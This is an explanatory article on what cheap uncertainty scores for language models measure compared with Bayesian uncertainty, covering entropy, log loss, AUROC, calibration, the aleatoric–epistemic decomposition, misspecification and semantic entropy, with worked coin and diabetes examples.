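# What cheap uncertainty scores for AI models measure, compared with Bayesian uncertainty

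## Cheap uncertainty scores and how they are judged

An uncertainty score is a number that accompanies an AI model's answer and is meant to be higher when the answer deserves less trust. Developers use such scores to decide when a system should abstain, ask the user for clarification or reason for longer. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, produce false statements (hallucinations) in the same fluent tone as true ones, and asking a model how sure it is doesn't help much in telling them apart. In *A Survey on Uncertainty Quantification of Large Language Models*, Shorinwa, Mei and colleagues (2025) give the example of a model that wrongly answered a question about the lowest temperature ever recorded in Antarctica and, when asked how sure it was, replied that it was "100% confident".

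Bayesian probability theory defines uncertainty exactly, using the posterior (the probabilities of competing hypotheses given the data). For a model with billions of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, the exact posterior usually can't be computed. Researchers have therefore built dozens of scores that take less computation, but it is much less clear what these measure.

### From one question to many answers

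Many of the scores start from the model's predictive distribution, the probabilities it assigns to the possible answers to one input. In an image classifier, for example, the last layer gives each label a raw number. The softmax function then exponentiates these numbers and divides each by the total, so that they add up to one. Raw numbers of 2, 1 and 0 for "cat", "dog" and "fox" become probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

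A language model repeats this step for every token, which is a word or a piece of a word. It computes a probability for each token in its vocabulary, one token joins the text, and the computation runs again on the longer text. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the steps: three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 make an answer with probability 0.36. (Long answers therefore come out improbable just for being long, which is why some scores average over tokens.)

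Greedy decoding always chooses the most probable next token, so the answer stays the same every time. Sampling draws the next token at random according to the probabilities, with a setting called temperature controlling the amount of randomness. Ten runs of an unchanged model on the same question can therefore give four different answers. *The Origins of Stochasticity* (Ou, Liang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this variation from variation due to rewording the question and variation due to different parameters.

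Answers can differ in wording but mean the same thing. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, gives the example of "10 cents" and "$0.10". Researchers therefore often group answers with the same meaning into semantic classes and work with the probability distribution over those classes, written *p* here.

The right shape for *p* depends on the question, as two examples from *The Illusion of Certainty* (Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues, 2026) show. "Which hormone do I lack if I have type 1 diabetes?" has one right answer, insulin. "Which medication should I take for type 2 diabetes?" has several plausible answers, including metformin, sulfonylureas and DPP-4 inhibitors, which are not equally likely. The true answer distribution, *p\**, gives the real probabilities of the answers given the question. It assigns all the probability to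 insulin for the first question but spreads it over several medications for the second, so further training would not make a good model's answer to the second question narrower.

For questions without a single answer, *p\** is rarely known. Tomov and colleagues estimated it for a set of factual questions by counting how often each fact appears in English Wikipedia. For "What is the name of one princess in Frozen?" they counted 188 mentions for Elsa and 91 for Anna, which gives probabilities of 0.67 and 0.33. Frequency of mention is a debatable measure of an answer's true probability, but it does provide a numerical estimate.

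### Entropy, KL divergence and log loss

Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is:

H(*p*) = −Σ *p*(*y*) log *p*(*y*)

The sum runs over the possible answers *y*, and the logarithm is natural. If one answer has probability 1, the entropy is 0. For Elsa and Anna at 0.67 and 0.33 it is 0.63, for an even split between two answers it is 0.69, and for three nearly equal answers it is about 1.1. A model with perfect knowledge of both diabetes questions would have zero entropy on the insulin question and clearly more than zero on the medication question. Entropy is appealing in large part because it depends only on *p*, so anyone with access to *p* can compute it without knowing the right answer.

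Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, compares two distributions:

KL(*p\**‖*p*) = Σ *p\**(*y*) log [*p\**(*y*) / *p*(*y*)]

The divergence is zero when the model's distribution matches the true one and grows as the two become more different. If a model splits its probability evenly between Elsa and Anna, the divergence is 0.06, since the model is only slightly off. Adding the entropy of *p\**, 0.63, gives the cross-entropy, 0.69. Tomov and colleagues treat this sum as the total uncertainty. The entropy of *p\** is the aleatoric part, which more data of the same kind would not remove. The divergence is the epistemic part, which comes from what the model has failed to learn.

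When only one answer is right, the entropy of *p\** is zero and the divergence is −log *p*(right answer), known as the log loss. If the right answer is insulin, a model that gives it a probability of 0.9 has a log loss of 0.11.

Now take two imaginary models that both do worse than that on the insulin question:

| | Insulin | Cortisol | Dopamine | Entropy | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 1.03 | 0.69 |
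| Model B | 0.03 | 0.97 | 0 | 0.13 | 3.51 |

Model A is far more uncertain as measured by entropy, but model B has a much higher log loss because it puts most of its probability on the wrong hormone. Both columns are correct. However, a deployed system can only fill in the entropy column, because log loss requires the right answer, which users don't have when they need an uncertainty score.

### The families of cheap score

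The published methods number well over a hundred, but most of them follow one of six recipes:

- Token probabilities: take the probabilities that the model gave to the tokens it produced, and multiply or average them.
- Agreement among sampled answers: run the same question several times and measure how far the answers scatter in meaning.
- Ensembles and dropout: run several separately trained models, or one model several times with random parts switched off, and measure how much the predictions differ.
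- Distance from training data: convert the input into the model's internal activations and measure how far they lie from those of familiar examples.
- Probes: collect answers already marked right or wrong, and train a small classifier to predict the mark from the model's internal activations.
- Stated confidence: ask the model how sure it is, in words or as a percentage.

These scores differ in how much computation they need. Token probabilities take only a single run of the model. Agreement multiplies the computation for every answer by the number of samples, which was 20 in Liang and colleagues' experiments. Ensembles need the most, since someone has to train and run each member, and few people have the resources to do that with large language models. Some researchers instead train several small add-on modules for one shared model. The choice of score also depends on access, because a user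 who can see only a model's text is mostly limited to agreement and stated confidence.

The families overlap. P(True), for example, is the probability a model gives to the token "True" when it is shown its own answer and asked whether the answer is true, so it is partly a token probability and partly a stated confidence. Methods in different families can also aim to measure different things. The prompt in *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty* (2026) defines uncertainty as "the probability that your answer would be wrong", whereas entropy across sampled answers is not a probability.

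Scores from different families flagged mostly different questions in a test by Chen, Da and colleagues (2026), whose paper *Position* argues that most uncertainty scores for language models amount to a form of clustering. Using one model and one question set, they took the tenth of the questions that each of three scores marked as most uncertain. For each pair of lists, they divided the number of shared questions by the number on either list. The resulting overlap ranged from 0.08 to 0.22. If each list held 100 questions, 0.08 would mean about 15 in common, while two lists drawn at random would share about 10. The test is small, and scores with many ties near the top would overlap less for that reason alone. Still, three measures of the same quantity should overlap more than this.

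### Ranking and calibration

To test a score, researchers typically take questions with known answers, have the model answer them, and mark each answer right or wrong, either by comparing its words with a reference answer or by having another model judge it. They then check how well the score agrees with the marks, though the marking has problems of its own.

One test of an uncertainty score is discrimination, or how well it ranks wrong answers above right ones. The usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer has a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right answer, with ties counting as half. Suppose three right answers score 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6, and two wrong answers score 0.5 and 0.9. The wrong answer scores higher in five of the six possible pairs of one wrong and one right answer,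 so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Liang and colleagues trained probes on both the internal activations and the sampled answers of one small model. The probes reached AUROCs of 0.91 on trivia questions and 0.81 on a multiple-choice exam.

Calibration is how closely a model's stated probabilities match how often it is right. If a model puts 70% confidence on each of 100 answers, about 70 of them should be right. If only 50 are, the model is overconfident by 20 percentage points. A common summary is the expected calibration error, which is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across bins of answers grouped by confidence.

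A score can be well calibrated and still rank answers poorly, or the reverse. If a model is right 70% of the time, a score that reports 70% confidence for every answer is perfectly calibrated, as Liang and colleagues point out for scores of this kind, but it is useless for ranking, with an AUROC of 0.5. A score that reports 99% confidence for every right answer and 98% for every wrong one ranks the answers perfectly, but anyone who took the 98% at face value would be badly misled. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so multiplying them all by a thousand would not change it.

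Many studies judge uncertainty scores only by how well they rank answers. Of the 159 papers that Liang and colleagues surveyed, 146 tested scores against correctness, and 81 of those reported only ranking measures. A catalogue by Ou and colleagues lists a calibration test for every Bayesian method but only a ranking test for most methods based on agreement among answers. This is partly unavoidable, because an entropy of 1.03 cannot be compared with a frequency until someone converts it into a probability. Even so, the most popular cheap scores have mostly been tested in ways that ignore the size of the number.

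### Uncertainty without a label

Papers describe these scores as measuring uncertainty, but test whether the scores predict errors. *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (2026) is typical. It defines the task as measuring how much doubt a model exhibits about what it generates, without mentioning correctness, and then treats a higher AUROC against correctness as the sign of a good uncertainty estimator.

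Researchers test uncertainty scores against whether the model's answers are correct because that is the closest thing they can look up. No dataset records how uncertain a given model should have been about insulin, for example. Tomov and colleagues note that most methods for language models don't explicitly target epistemic uncertainty, and that the tests treat the score as a surrogate for the model's error.

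In model B's case, with 97% on cortisol, low entropy accurately measures how concentrated the answers are but is a very poor warning of error. Chen and colleagues consider the objection that a good score should indicate high confidence here, since the fault lies with the model's belief and not with the measurement. They reply that such a score is useless as a safeguard, and that by adopting AUROC the field has already chosen to track truth. Both points seem fair.

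The objection is about what a score means, while the reply is about what people need it for, so a score could do well by one standard and badly by the other.

An uncertainty score is principled if it was derived from an explicit definition of the quantity to be measured, either exactly or as an approximation with a known error. A heuristic score is justified by how well it works in tests. By that standard, most published scores for language models are heuristic. Bakman, Kang and colleagues (2025) make the same point, "with a few exceptions", in *Uncertainty as Feature Gaps*, and add that text generation has no widely accepted framework like the one for classification.

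A heuristic score with an AUROC of 0.91 is useful. Its weakness is that nothing outside the test, including any definition of uncertainty, determines how many samples to draw, what temperature to use, or how similar two answers must be to count as the same. Chen and colleagues point out that such choices change the scores substantially. Near temperature zero, every sample is the same, so an agreement score has no variation to measure and its AUROC often falls to 0.5.

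Many methods also mix the two. Bakman and colleagues start from the KL divergence between the true distribution and the model's. They replace the unknown true distribution with that of the same model under a perfect prompt, and prove that the divergence is at most a constant times the distance between the model's final-layer activations under the actual and perfect prompts. Nobody has the perfect prompt, so for questions about a supplied document they hypothesise that three features account for most of the distance: whether the model relies on the document, understands it, and answers honestly. This choice of features is an educated guess, which they tested by measuring how well the finished score separates right answers from wrong ones.

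## What uncertainty means in Bayesian theory

Bayesian theory treats probabilities as degrees of belief and gives a rule for revising them when data arrive. It defines uncertainty by those beliefs and the loss from being wrong, so it is a useful standard for judging uncertainty scores that take little compute.

### From prior to prediction

Bayesian inference starts with a set of hypotheses. The prior is the probability of each hypothesis before the data arrive, and the likelihood is the probability of the observed data if that hypothesis is true. Bayes' rule multiplies the two and divides by the total over all hypotheses:

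P(θ | data) = P(data | θ) P(θ) / P(data)

Here θ (theta) stands for a hypothesis, and the left-hand side is the posterior. Suppose a coin is either fair or two-headed, with prior probability 1/2 for each, and it lands heads three times in a row. A fair coin does that with probability 1/8 and a two-headed coin with probability 1, so the posterior is 1/9 for fair and 8/9 for two-headed.

The prediction for the next toss is the average of the hypotheses' predictions, weighted by the posterior: 1/9 × 1/2 + 8/9 × 1 = 17/18, or about 94% heads. This average is the posterior predictive distribution, which serves as *p*. In a neural network, every possible setting of the parameters is a hypothesis. An ordinary trained network has only one setting, so researchers use ensembles and similar methods to approximate the rest of the posterior.

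Often the chance of heads could be anything from 0 to 1. Under a uniform prior, all these values are equally likely. The posterior after some tosses is then a Beta distribution, which is described by two numbers. The uniform prior is Beta(1,1), each head adds one to the first number, and each tail adds one to the second. The predicted probability of heads on the next toss is the first number divided by the sum of both, so a single head gives Beta(2,1) and a prediction of 2/3.

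Bayesian uncertainty depends on the choice of prior, strongly when data are scarce and less as data accumulate. For coin tosses, *Calibrated and uncertain?* (Grefsrud, Buanes and Blaser, 2025) compares the uniform prior with Haldane's prior, Beta(0,0), under which the prediction equals the observed frequency of heads. After a single toss that lands heads, Haldane's prior leads to complete confidence that the next toss will also be heads.

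### Uncertainty as expected loss

Bickford Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, define uncertainty through decisions, building on older work in statistics. Someone has to choose an action *a* before learning the outcome *z*, and a loss function ℓ(*a*, *z*) gives the cost. They use their own beliefs *p* to work out the expected loss of each action and choose the action with the lowest. Their uncertainty is the loss they still expect:

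h[*p*] = min over *a* of E[ℓ(*a*, *z*)], with *z* drawn from *p*

With squared loss, the action is to name a number, and the loss is the squared difference between that number and the outcome. The mean of *p* minimizes the expected loss, which then equals the variance of *p*. If heads counts as 1 and tails as 0, someone who believes heads has a 50% chance should name 0.5, and their uncertainty is 0.25.

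With log loss, the action is to report a whole distribution. Someone who believes *p* but reports *a* expects a loss equal to the cross-entropy, H(*p*) + KL(*p*‖*a*). Reporting *p* itself minimizes this expected loss, leaving the entropy H(*p*).

Entropy and variance are therefore two cases of one definition. Zero-one loss, which is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, gives a third. Under this loss, the best action is to name the most probable answer, and the uncertainty is one minus that answer's probability.

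These measures can rank the same beliefs differently. Suppose Ann splits her belief evenly between two answers, while Bob gives 60% to one answer and 10% to each of four others. Ann is more uncertain under zero-one loss (0.5 against Bob's 0.4), but Bob is more uncertain under log loss (1.23 against Ann's 0.69). The right measure depends on what it will be used for, and Bickford Smith and colleagues conclude that people who face different decisions shouldn't necessarily use the same one.

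The definition uses a person's own beliefs throughout. Model B puts 97% probability on cortisol, so its uncertainty under zero-one loss is only 0.03. This is the correct Bayesian figure for anyone with those beliefs.

### Two coins with the same prediction

The expected loss doesn't show whether learning more would help. For log loss, a standard identity from information theory separates the two parts:

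H(*Y*) = E[H(*Y* | θ)] + I(*Y*; θ)

The left-hand side is the total uncertainty, measured as the entropy of the posterior predictive distribution. The next term, the expected conditional entropy, is the entropy of each hypothesis's prediction, averaged over the posterior. This is the uncertainty that would remain, on average, if we learned the true hypothesis. The last term, the mutual information, is the expected reduction in entropy from learning it. It also equals the average KL divergence from each hypothesis's prediction to the combined prediction, so it is zero when all the hypotheses make the same prediction and large when they make confident but conflicting predictions.

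*Subjective Risk Decomposition* (Alamri, Caprio and Brown, 2026) credits Yarin Gal's 2016 thesis with introducing this split as a framework for machine learning. Researchers commonly interpret the expected conditional entropy as aleatoric uncertainty and the mutual information as epistemic uncertainty.

Suppose two coins have the same uniform prior for their chance of heads. Nobody has tossed the new coin. The tested coin has landed heads 50 times in 100 tosses, so its posterior is Beta(51,51), which puts about 95% of the probability between 0.40 and 0.60. Both distributions are symmetric around 0.5, so the prediction for either coin is 50% heads, with an entropy of 0.693 nats.

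For a Beta(*k*,*k*) posterior, where *k* is a whole number, the expected conditional entropy is 1/(*k*+1) + 1/(*k*+2) + … + 1/(2*k*). For the new coin, *k* is 1 and the sum has one term, 1/2. For the tested coin the sum runs from 1/52 to 1/102 and comes to 0.688. Subtracting from 0.693 gives the mutual information:

| | New coin | Tested coin |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted chance of heads | 50% | 50% |
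| Total entropy | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| Expected conditional entropy | 0.500 | 0.688 |
| Mutual information | 0.193 | 0.005 |
| Predicted chance of heads after one more head | 66.7% | 50.5% |

The mutual information is about forty times higher for the new coin. Yet any score that depends only on the prediction for the next toss, such as the entropy, the variance or the top probability, is the same for both coins. Drawing a thousand samples from the prediction wouldn't distinguish them either, because the samples would only give a more precise estimate of the 50%.

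The two coins have different posteriors, which affects forecasts of more than one toss. The probability of ten heads in a row is 1 in 11 for the new coin but only about 1 in 680 for the tested one, because each head would raise the forecast for the new coin much more. A language model that gives 50% to each of two answers could be in the position of someone with either coin, and the 50% alone doesn't show which.

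### Mutual information and what data would remove

Mutual information is an expected reduction in entropy, and the actual reduction from more data can be very different. If the new coin is fair, the entropy of the next toss will end up at 0.693 after many tosses, so none of the uncertainty was reducible. If the coin is two-headed, tossing it will eventually remove all 0.693. The figure of 0.193 is the average reduction over the uniform prior.

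The estimate can have the wrong sign. If a fair coin lands heads on its first toss, the predicted probability of heads moves to 2/3, with an entropy of 0.637 and a mutual information of 0.137. The forecaster therefore expects further tosses to lower the entropy by 0.137 on average, but it will rise by 0.057 as the forecast returns to 50%.

Bickford Smith and colleagues measured how well mutual information estimates the long-run fall in entropy, using a simulated fair coin and data from a bell curve, after 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 observations. They chose simple models that allowed exact Bayesian updating and were sure to converge on the truth eventually. The estimates were still sometimes poor, though they improved as data accumulated. Better computation alone wouldn't fix the problem, because some of the error comes from having few data.

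Mutual information is still useful in active learning, where developers choose which examples are most worth paying someone to label. In that field it is called BALD. In Bickford Smith and colleagues' experiments, choosing examples by BALD gave better models than choosing them by total entropy, even though total entropy tended to estimate the long-run fall in uncertainty better. They suggest that BALD works because it approximates how much the next observation will narrow the posterior over parameters. Active learning proceeds in short steps, so the short-run effect is what matters. They don't claim that this holds in every setting.

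The amount of uncertainty that data can remove also depends on where the data come from. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) gives an example with two regions. All the training examples come from region 0, where the labels are fair coin flips. In region 1, every label equals the same hidden bit, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability. For a prediction in region 1, the mutual information between the label and the hidden bit is 0.693 nats. More examples from region 0 would not change it, while a single example from region 1 would reduce it to zero.

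Young uses this to prove that two common definitions of epistemic uncertainty are inconsistent. Epistemic uncertainty can't be both the mutual information and the part that vanishes with more training data, because in this case all the uncertainty is mutual information and none of it vanishes. Young accepts that the contradiction disappears if "reducible" means reducible by some kind of data, but points out that people who use the definition in practice usually mean more data of the same kind. Young proposes specifying which ways of gathering data count. Similarly, a language model won't learn a fact from more text of the kind it has already seen if such text never mentions that fact.

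### Disputes over the two names

The words "aleatoric" and "epistemic" also cause confusion. Bickford Smith and colleagues found that researchers use "aleatoric uncertainty" for at least four quantities: the randomness of the process that generated the training data, the randomness of the data used for evaluation, the entropy of the model's predictions after infinite data, and the expected conditional entropy. For one toss of a new coin that happens to be fair, the expected conditional entropy is 0.5 and the other three quantities are 0.693.

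They found that "epistemic uncertainty" is similarly used for several different quantities, including mutual information, the long-run fall in predictive entropy, and the entropy of the parameters. The entropy of the parameters is an especially poor substitute for the others in a neural network, because many different parameter settings can produce the same predictions, so the parameters may remain very uncertain after the predictions have settled.

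Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, object to the measures as well as the names. They argue that someone who knows nothing about a coin should have the highest possible epistemic uncertainty. But for the new coin, mutual information makes up only 28% of total entropy. It reaches its maximum, 0.693, for a coin known to be either two-headed or two-tailed, even though someone who knows this has ruled out every other possibility. Total entropy is the same in both cases because it depends only on the average prediction. Wimmer and colleagues conclude that mutual information measures conflict among hypotheses, not ignorance.

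The objection's arithmetic is right, but so is the usual account of mutual information. Mutual information measures how much knowing the true hypothesis would improve the prediction of one outcome under log loss. Learning the new coin's exact chance of heads would still leave most of the randomness in the next toss, so the mutual information is only 0.193. Learning whether a coin is two-headed or two-tailed would settle the next toss completely. The objection applies when people read mutual information as a measure of how little a model knows, which they often do.

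Another of their objections is harder to answer. Someone who doesn't know a coin's chance of heads doesn't know how random the coin is either, so the expected conditional entropy is only an estimate of the randomness in the world that it is supposed to measure. The true figure for the new coin could be anywhere from 0 to 0.693, and 0.5 is an average over the prior. A hundred tosses can move this estimate from 0.5 to 0.688 even though the coin hasn't changed.

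Wimmer and colleagues saw similar drift in image classifiers. They trained on between 1% and 100% of the available images and expected the aleatoric estimate to rise towards a constant value as the training data grew, but in three of four cases it started high and fell. These experiments used ensembles of ten networks and another approximation to the posterior, so the approximations may explain some of this behaviour. The coin example shows, though, that the estimate would still depend on what the learner knows even if it were calculated exactly.

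*Uncertainty Quantification Needs Reassessment for Large-language Model Agents* (Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci, 2025) lists seven schools of thought on the two terms. They disagree about how much epistemic uncertainty there is in the case of the coin that is either two-headed or two-tailed. Researchers who define epistemic uncertainty as disagreement would call it maximal, while those who count the hypotheses that are still possible would call it close to minimal. For those who define it by distance from the training data, it depends on how many similar examples the model has seen.

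The schools also disagree about how to classify the error from a model that is too simple, such as a straight line fitted to curved data. Some researchers count this error as aleatoric because no amount of data will remove it, while others count it as epistemic because a more flexible model would remove it.

The boundary is even less clear in conversation. Kirchhof and colleagues give the example of a user who asks when the first Harry Potter film came out, without naming a country. More training would not enable a model to tell from the question alone which release date the user wants. But a chatbot can easily remove the uncertainty by asking which country they mean.

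Kirchhof and colleagues also cite a 2024 benchmark by Mucsányi and others, which found rank correlations of 0.8 to 0.999 between aleatoric and epistemic estimates across a wide range of methods. When two scores rank inputs in nearly the same order, reporting both adds very little in practice.

### The case for keeping the distinction

*Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) compares a coin flip with the question of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means "head" or "tail". Someone who knows no Swahili may give each answer a 50% probability in both cases, but a dictionary can remove only the uncertainty about the word.

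If that person has to answer immediately, the source of the uncertainty makes no difference, because the best answer depends only on *p*. Hüllermeier and Waegeman note that Bayesians often make this argument against separating the two kinds of uncertainty. The argument fails when the person can decline to answer, wait or look something up. *Uncertainty Quantification in Pairwise Difference Learning for Classification* (2026) makes the same point about collecting data, which is worthwhile only when much of the uncertainty is epistemic. Many AI systems can now search for information or ask the user, so they also need a way to estimate whether doing so would help.

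Some writers doubt that the distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty rests on any objective randomness. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) points out that someone who knew the full physical state of a coin could predict the toss better than chance. Uncertainty that is aleatoric in one model can therefore be epistemic in a more detailed one. *It's all in your head* (2026) goes further and treats every probability as a personal degree of belief, including those for dice and coins.

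But even someone who takes that view can keep both terms of the decomposition. The statistician Bruno de Finetti proved that if their beliefs about an endless series of coin tosses don't depend on the order of the results, they must assign probabilities as if the coin had an unknown long-run frequency of heads. This amounts to having a prior over that frequency and treating the tosses as independent once it is fixed. Uncertainty about the frequency is different from uncertainty about a toss given the frequency, even if both are only descriptions of the person's beliefs.

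Whether uncertainty counts as epistemic depends on people's choices. Alamri and colleagues describe a developer with several trained models that disagree. If the developer plans to deploy one at random, the disagreement is uncertainty about which model will be in use, which researchers would normally call epistemic. If the developer deploys the average of all the models, the same disagreement becomes part of the entropy of a single prediction, which researchers would normally call aleatoric. The total uncertainty is the same in both cases. Alamri and colleagues argue that measures of uncertainty follow from the choice of loss and setup, and that several measures can coexist once those choices are explicit.

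Some evidence suggests that separate scores can measure different things. *Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic-Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) describes a system that gets its epistemic score from the variance across an ensemble and learns its aleatoric score separately. On a dataset that records disagreement among human annotators, the aleatoric score had a correlation of 0.78 with that disagreement but didn't track the model's errors, while the epistemic score rose with the errors. The aleatoric score tracked human disagreement only when the dataset included labels for it, so the separation required extra information. The very high correlations in the earlier benchmark may be partly due to methods that compute both scores from the same predictions.

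Kirchhof and colleagues would also keep the terms, which they consider useful for discussing training and for choosing which data to label, as long as authors say exactly what they mean. This seems right, since the quantities are well defined and most of the disputes are about which quantity each term should refer to.

### Coherence and misspecification

Bayesian theory guarantees coherence, meaning that a person's beliefs and choices are consistent with one another. As Alamri and colleagues explain, the statistician Leonard Savage showed that choosing the action with the lowest expected loss amounts to following seven postulates of rational behaviour, which forbid, for example, contradictory rankings of the options. The theory also guarantees that the chosen action is optimal given the person's beliefs, but Bickford Smith and colleagues stress that this doesn't imply that the beliefs match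 reality.

A Bayesian whose prior and likelihood describe the world correctly is calibrated on average. For example, suppose a bag holds a huge number of coins whose chances of heads are spread uniformly from 0 to 1. If someone draws many coins and tosses each one twice, about two-thirds of those that land heads the first time will do so again, as a uniform prior predicts. If the prior is somewhat off but doesn't rule out the truth, enough data will correct the error in a simple case like a coin.

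Under misspecification, none of the hypotheses is true, and more data may not improve predictions. Suppose a forecaster believes that a coin lands heads either 99% of the time or 1% of the time, with equal prior probability, but it actually lands heads 60% of the time. After 100 tosses with 60 heads, Bayes' rule gives odds of 99²⁰ to 1, or roughly 10⁴⁰ to 1, in favour of the 99% hypothesis. The forecaster then predicts heads with 99% confidence and is wrong 40% of the time.

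The mutual information in this example is almost zero, since one hypothesis has almost all the probability. The total entropy is 0.056, which is the log loss that the forecaster expects per toss. The actual average is 1.85, far worse than the 0.693 from always predicting 50%. Further tosses will only make the forecaster more certain. The calculation is correct and exact, and the error comes from the list of hypotheses, which the calculation takes as given.

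Neither term of the entropy decomposition includes this kind of error, because both come from the posterior. Alamri and colleagues add it as a separate term. They draw outcomes *y* from the model's predictive distribution *p* and average −log *p\**(*y*), where *p\** is the true distribution. This average equals the sum of the expected conditional entropy, the mutual information and KL(*p*‖*p\**). In the forecaster's case, the divergence is 0.46, about eight times the other two terms together, but only someone who knows the coin's true chance of heads can calculate it.

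Researchers classify doubt about the hypotheses themselves in different ways. Hüllermeier and Waegeman call it model uncertainty and count it as epistemic. *The frame problem in quantitative practice* (2026) treats it as a third kind, ontological uncertainty, which covers doubt about whether an analysis has the right variables, categories and class of model. Wimmer and colleagues say this doubt is hard to handle formally and analyses often leave it out. It can remain even when mutual information is zero.

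Bickford Smith and colleagues therefore say that uncertainty alone can't show whether a model deserves trust, and that someone has to check the model against an outside source. A record of past tosses would be enough to check the forecaster. If the chance of heads were 99%, there would be about one tail in 100 tosses, but the record has 40 tails in 100.

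## Spread among a model's own answers

Checking a model against an outside record requires labelled data, so most published scores for language models use only the model's own predictive distribution *p*. They measure output spread, which is how much the model's answers would vary if it answered the same question many times.

As the diabetes questions showed, a model can be well informed and still give varied answers, or be misinformed and give consistent ones, so spread is not a measure of ignorance. Spread also depends on the sampling temperature, which can be changed without changing what the model has learned. For the labels "cat", "dog" and "fox" with raw numbers 2, 1 and 0, the entropy is 0.83 nats. Halving the temperature doubles the raw numbers before the softmax, which raises the top probability from 0.67 to 0.87 and lowers the entropy to 0.44.

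In Bayesian terms, a trained network is a single setting of θ, and the entropy of its answers is H(*Y* | θ) for that setting. With no other hypotheses to compare, the mutual information is zero, no matter what the model has failed to learn. *Improving Uncertainty Estimation through Semantically Diverse Language Generation* (2024) therefore derives semantic entropy, the best-known score of this kind, as a measure of aleatoric uncertainty. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023) introduced the score in *Semantic Uncertainty* and treated predictive entropy as the total uncertainty of a prediction. Which interpretation applies depends on whether the network counts as one hypothesis or as a forecaster whose *p* already averages over what it hasn't learned. Developers mostly want the score to reveal gaps in a model's knowledge, but neither aleatoric nor total uncertainty isolates those gaps.

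### Token entropy and sequence probability

The measures of spread that take the least compute need only one answer. Token entropy is the entropy of the next-token distribution at one step, usually averaged over the answer's tokens. Sequence probability is the probability of the whole answer, which was 0.36 in the earlier three-token example, or 1.02 as a negative logarithm.

To offset the effect of length, many scores divide that logarithm by the number of tokens, which here gives 0.34. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) interpret this step as assuming that expected uncertainty doesn't depend on length, and say it has little theoretical justification. The assumption can also be false. Kuhn and colleagues point out that a long reply may deserve more doubt when a trivia question has a short reference answer.

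A bigger problem is that these measures count variation in wording as uncertainty. Suppose a model asked for the capital of France answers "Paris" (probability 0.5), "It's Paris" (0.4) or "London" (0.1). The entropy over these three strings is 0.94. It would still be 0.94 if the second answer were "Rome", even though most of the probability would then be split between two cities instead of two phrasings of the same answer. Kuhn and colleagues add together the probabilities of answers that mean the same thing, which lowers the entropy in the original example to 0.33.

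### Semantic entropy

Semantic entropy applies this correction automatically, in three steps:

1. Sample several answers to the same question. Farquhar and colleagues drew ten at temperature 1. They also drew one at temperature 0.1 to serve as the model's best answer, which they marked right or wrong.
2. Group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each entails the other, so that if either is true the other must be too. Another language model makes this judgment, with the question supplied as context, because the single word "Paris" entails nothing by itself.
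3. Add up the probabilities of the answers in each group, rescale the totals so that they sum to one, and take the entropy. If the token probabilities are unavailable, the share of answers in each group can replace them.

If ten answers split by meaning into groups of six, three and one, the shares are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the entropy is 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90 nats. The maximum is 2.30 nats, reached when all ten answers differ in meaning. The entropy is 0 when they all have the same meaning, even if that meaning is wrong.

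The result only estimates the entropy of *p*. An answer with a probability of 5% is missing from ten samples about 60% of the time. The 2023 paper took an unweighted average of −log *p* over the groups, which would give 1.34 for the same 6/3/1 split, while the 2024 paper weights each group by its probability.

Grouping answers also introduces errors. Kuhn and colleagues labelled 300 generations by hand and found their entailment model 92.7% accurate on one set of questions and 95.5% on another. Farquhar and colleagues show a typical failure. When asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, a model sometimes answered "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998". The full date entails the year but not vice versa, so the answers fell into separate groups and the score wrongly indicated uncertainty.

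Semantic entropy did well in its early tests. Kuhn and colleagues ran it on OPT models with up to 30 billion parameters, where it predicted which answers were correct better than ordinary entropy or P(True), and by a wider margin in larger models. Farquhar and colleagues tested it on 30 combinations of models and question sets, using LLaMA 2, Falcon and Mistral models. Semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790, against 0.691 for entropy over wordings, 0.698 for P(True) and 0.687 for a probe.

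Both teams limited their claims about what the score detects. Farquhar and colleagues designed it to detect confabulations, which they define as answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that they change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. For example, when asked about the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, a model sometimes gave the right protein variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes the wrong one, G12D. They exclude errors that a model learned from false training data, and they don't try to separate aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty. Farquhar told the University of Oxford (2024), "If an LLM makes consistent mistakes, this new method won't catch that."

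They argued that confabulations were a main category of error, because the probe did worse even though it could in principle detect other errors too. That inference is weak, since the probe had only 400 training examples per question set and may have been a poor detector.

### What a single right answer guarantees

Kuhn, Farquhar and their colleagues showed that spread predicts errors, but they did not prove that it must. Tomov and colleagues prove two theorems for questions with one right answer. For these questions, their measure of epistemic uncertainty, KL(*p\**‖*p*), is the log loss.

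According to the first theorem, high entropy forces high log loss. A spread-out distribution can't put much probability on any single answer, including the right one. Suppose there are *K* possible answers and the entropy is at least δ. Let α be the highest probability that one answer could then have. The entropy for a given α is greatest when the other answers share the remainder equally, so α solves

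−α log α − (1 − α) log[(1 − α)/(*K* − 1)] = δ

and the log loss is at least −log α. Model A, which spread its belief over three hormones, has an entropy of 1.03. No distribution over three answers with that much entropy can put more than about 51% on one of them, so the log loss is at least 0.67 whichever hormone is right. Model A's actual loss is 0.69.

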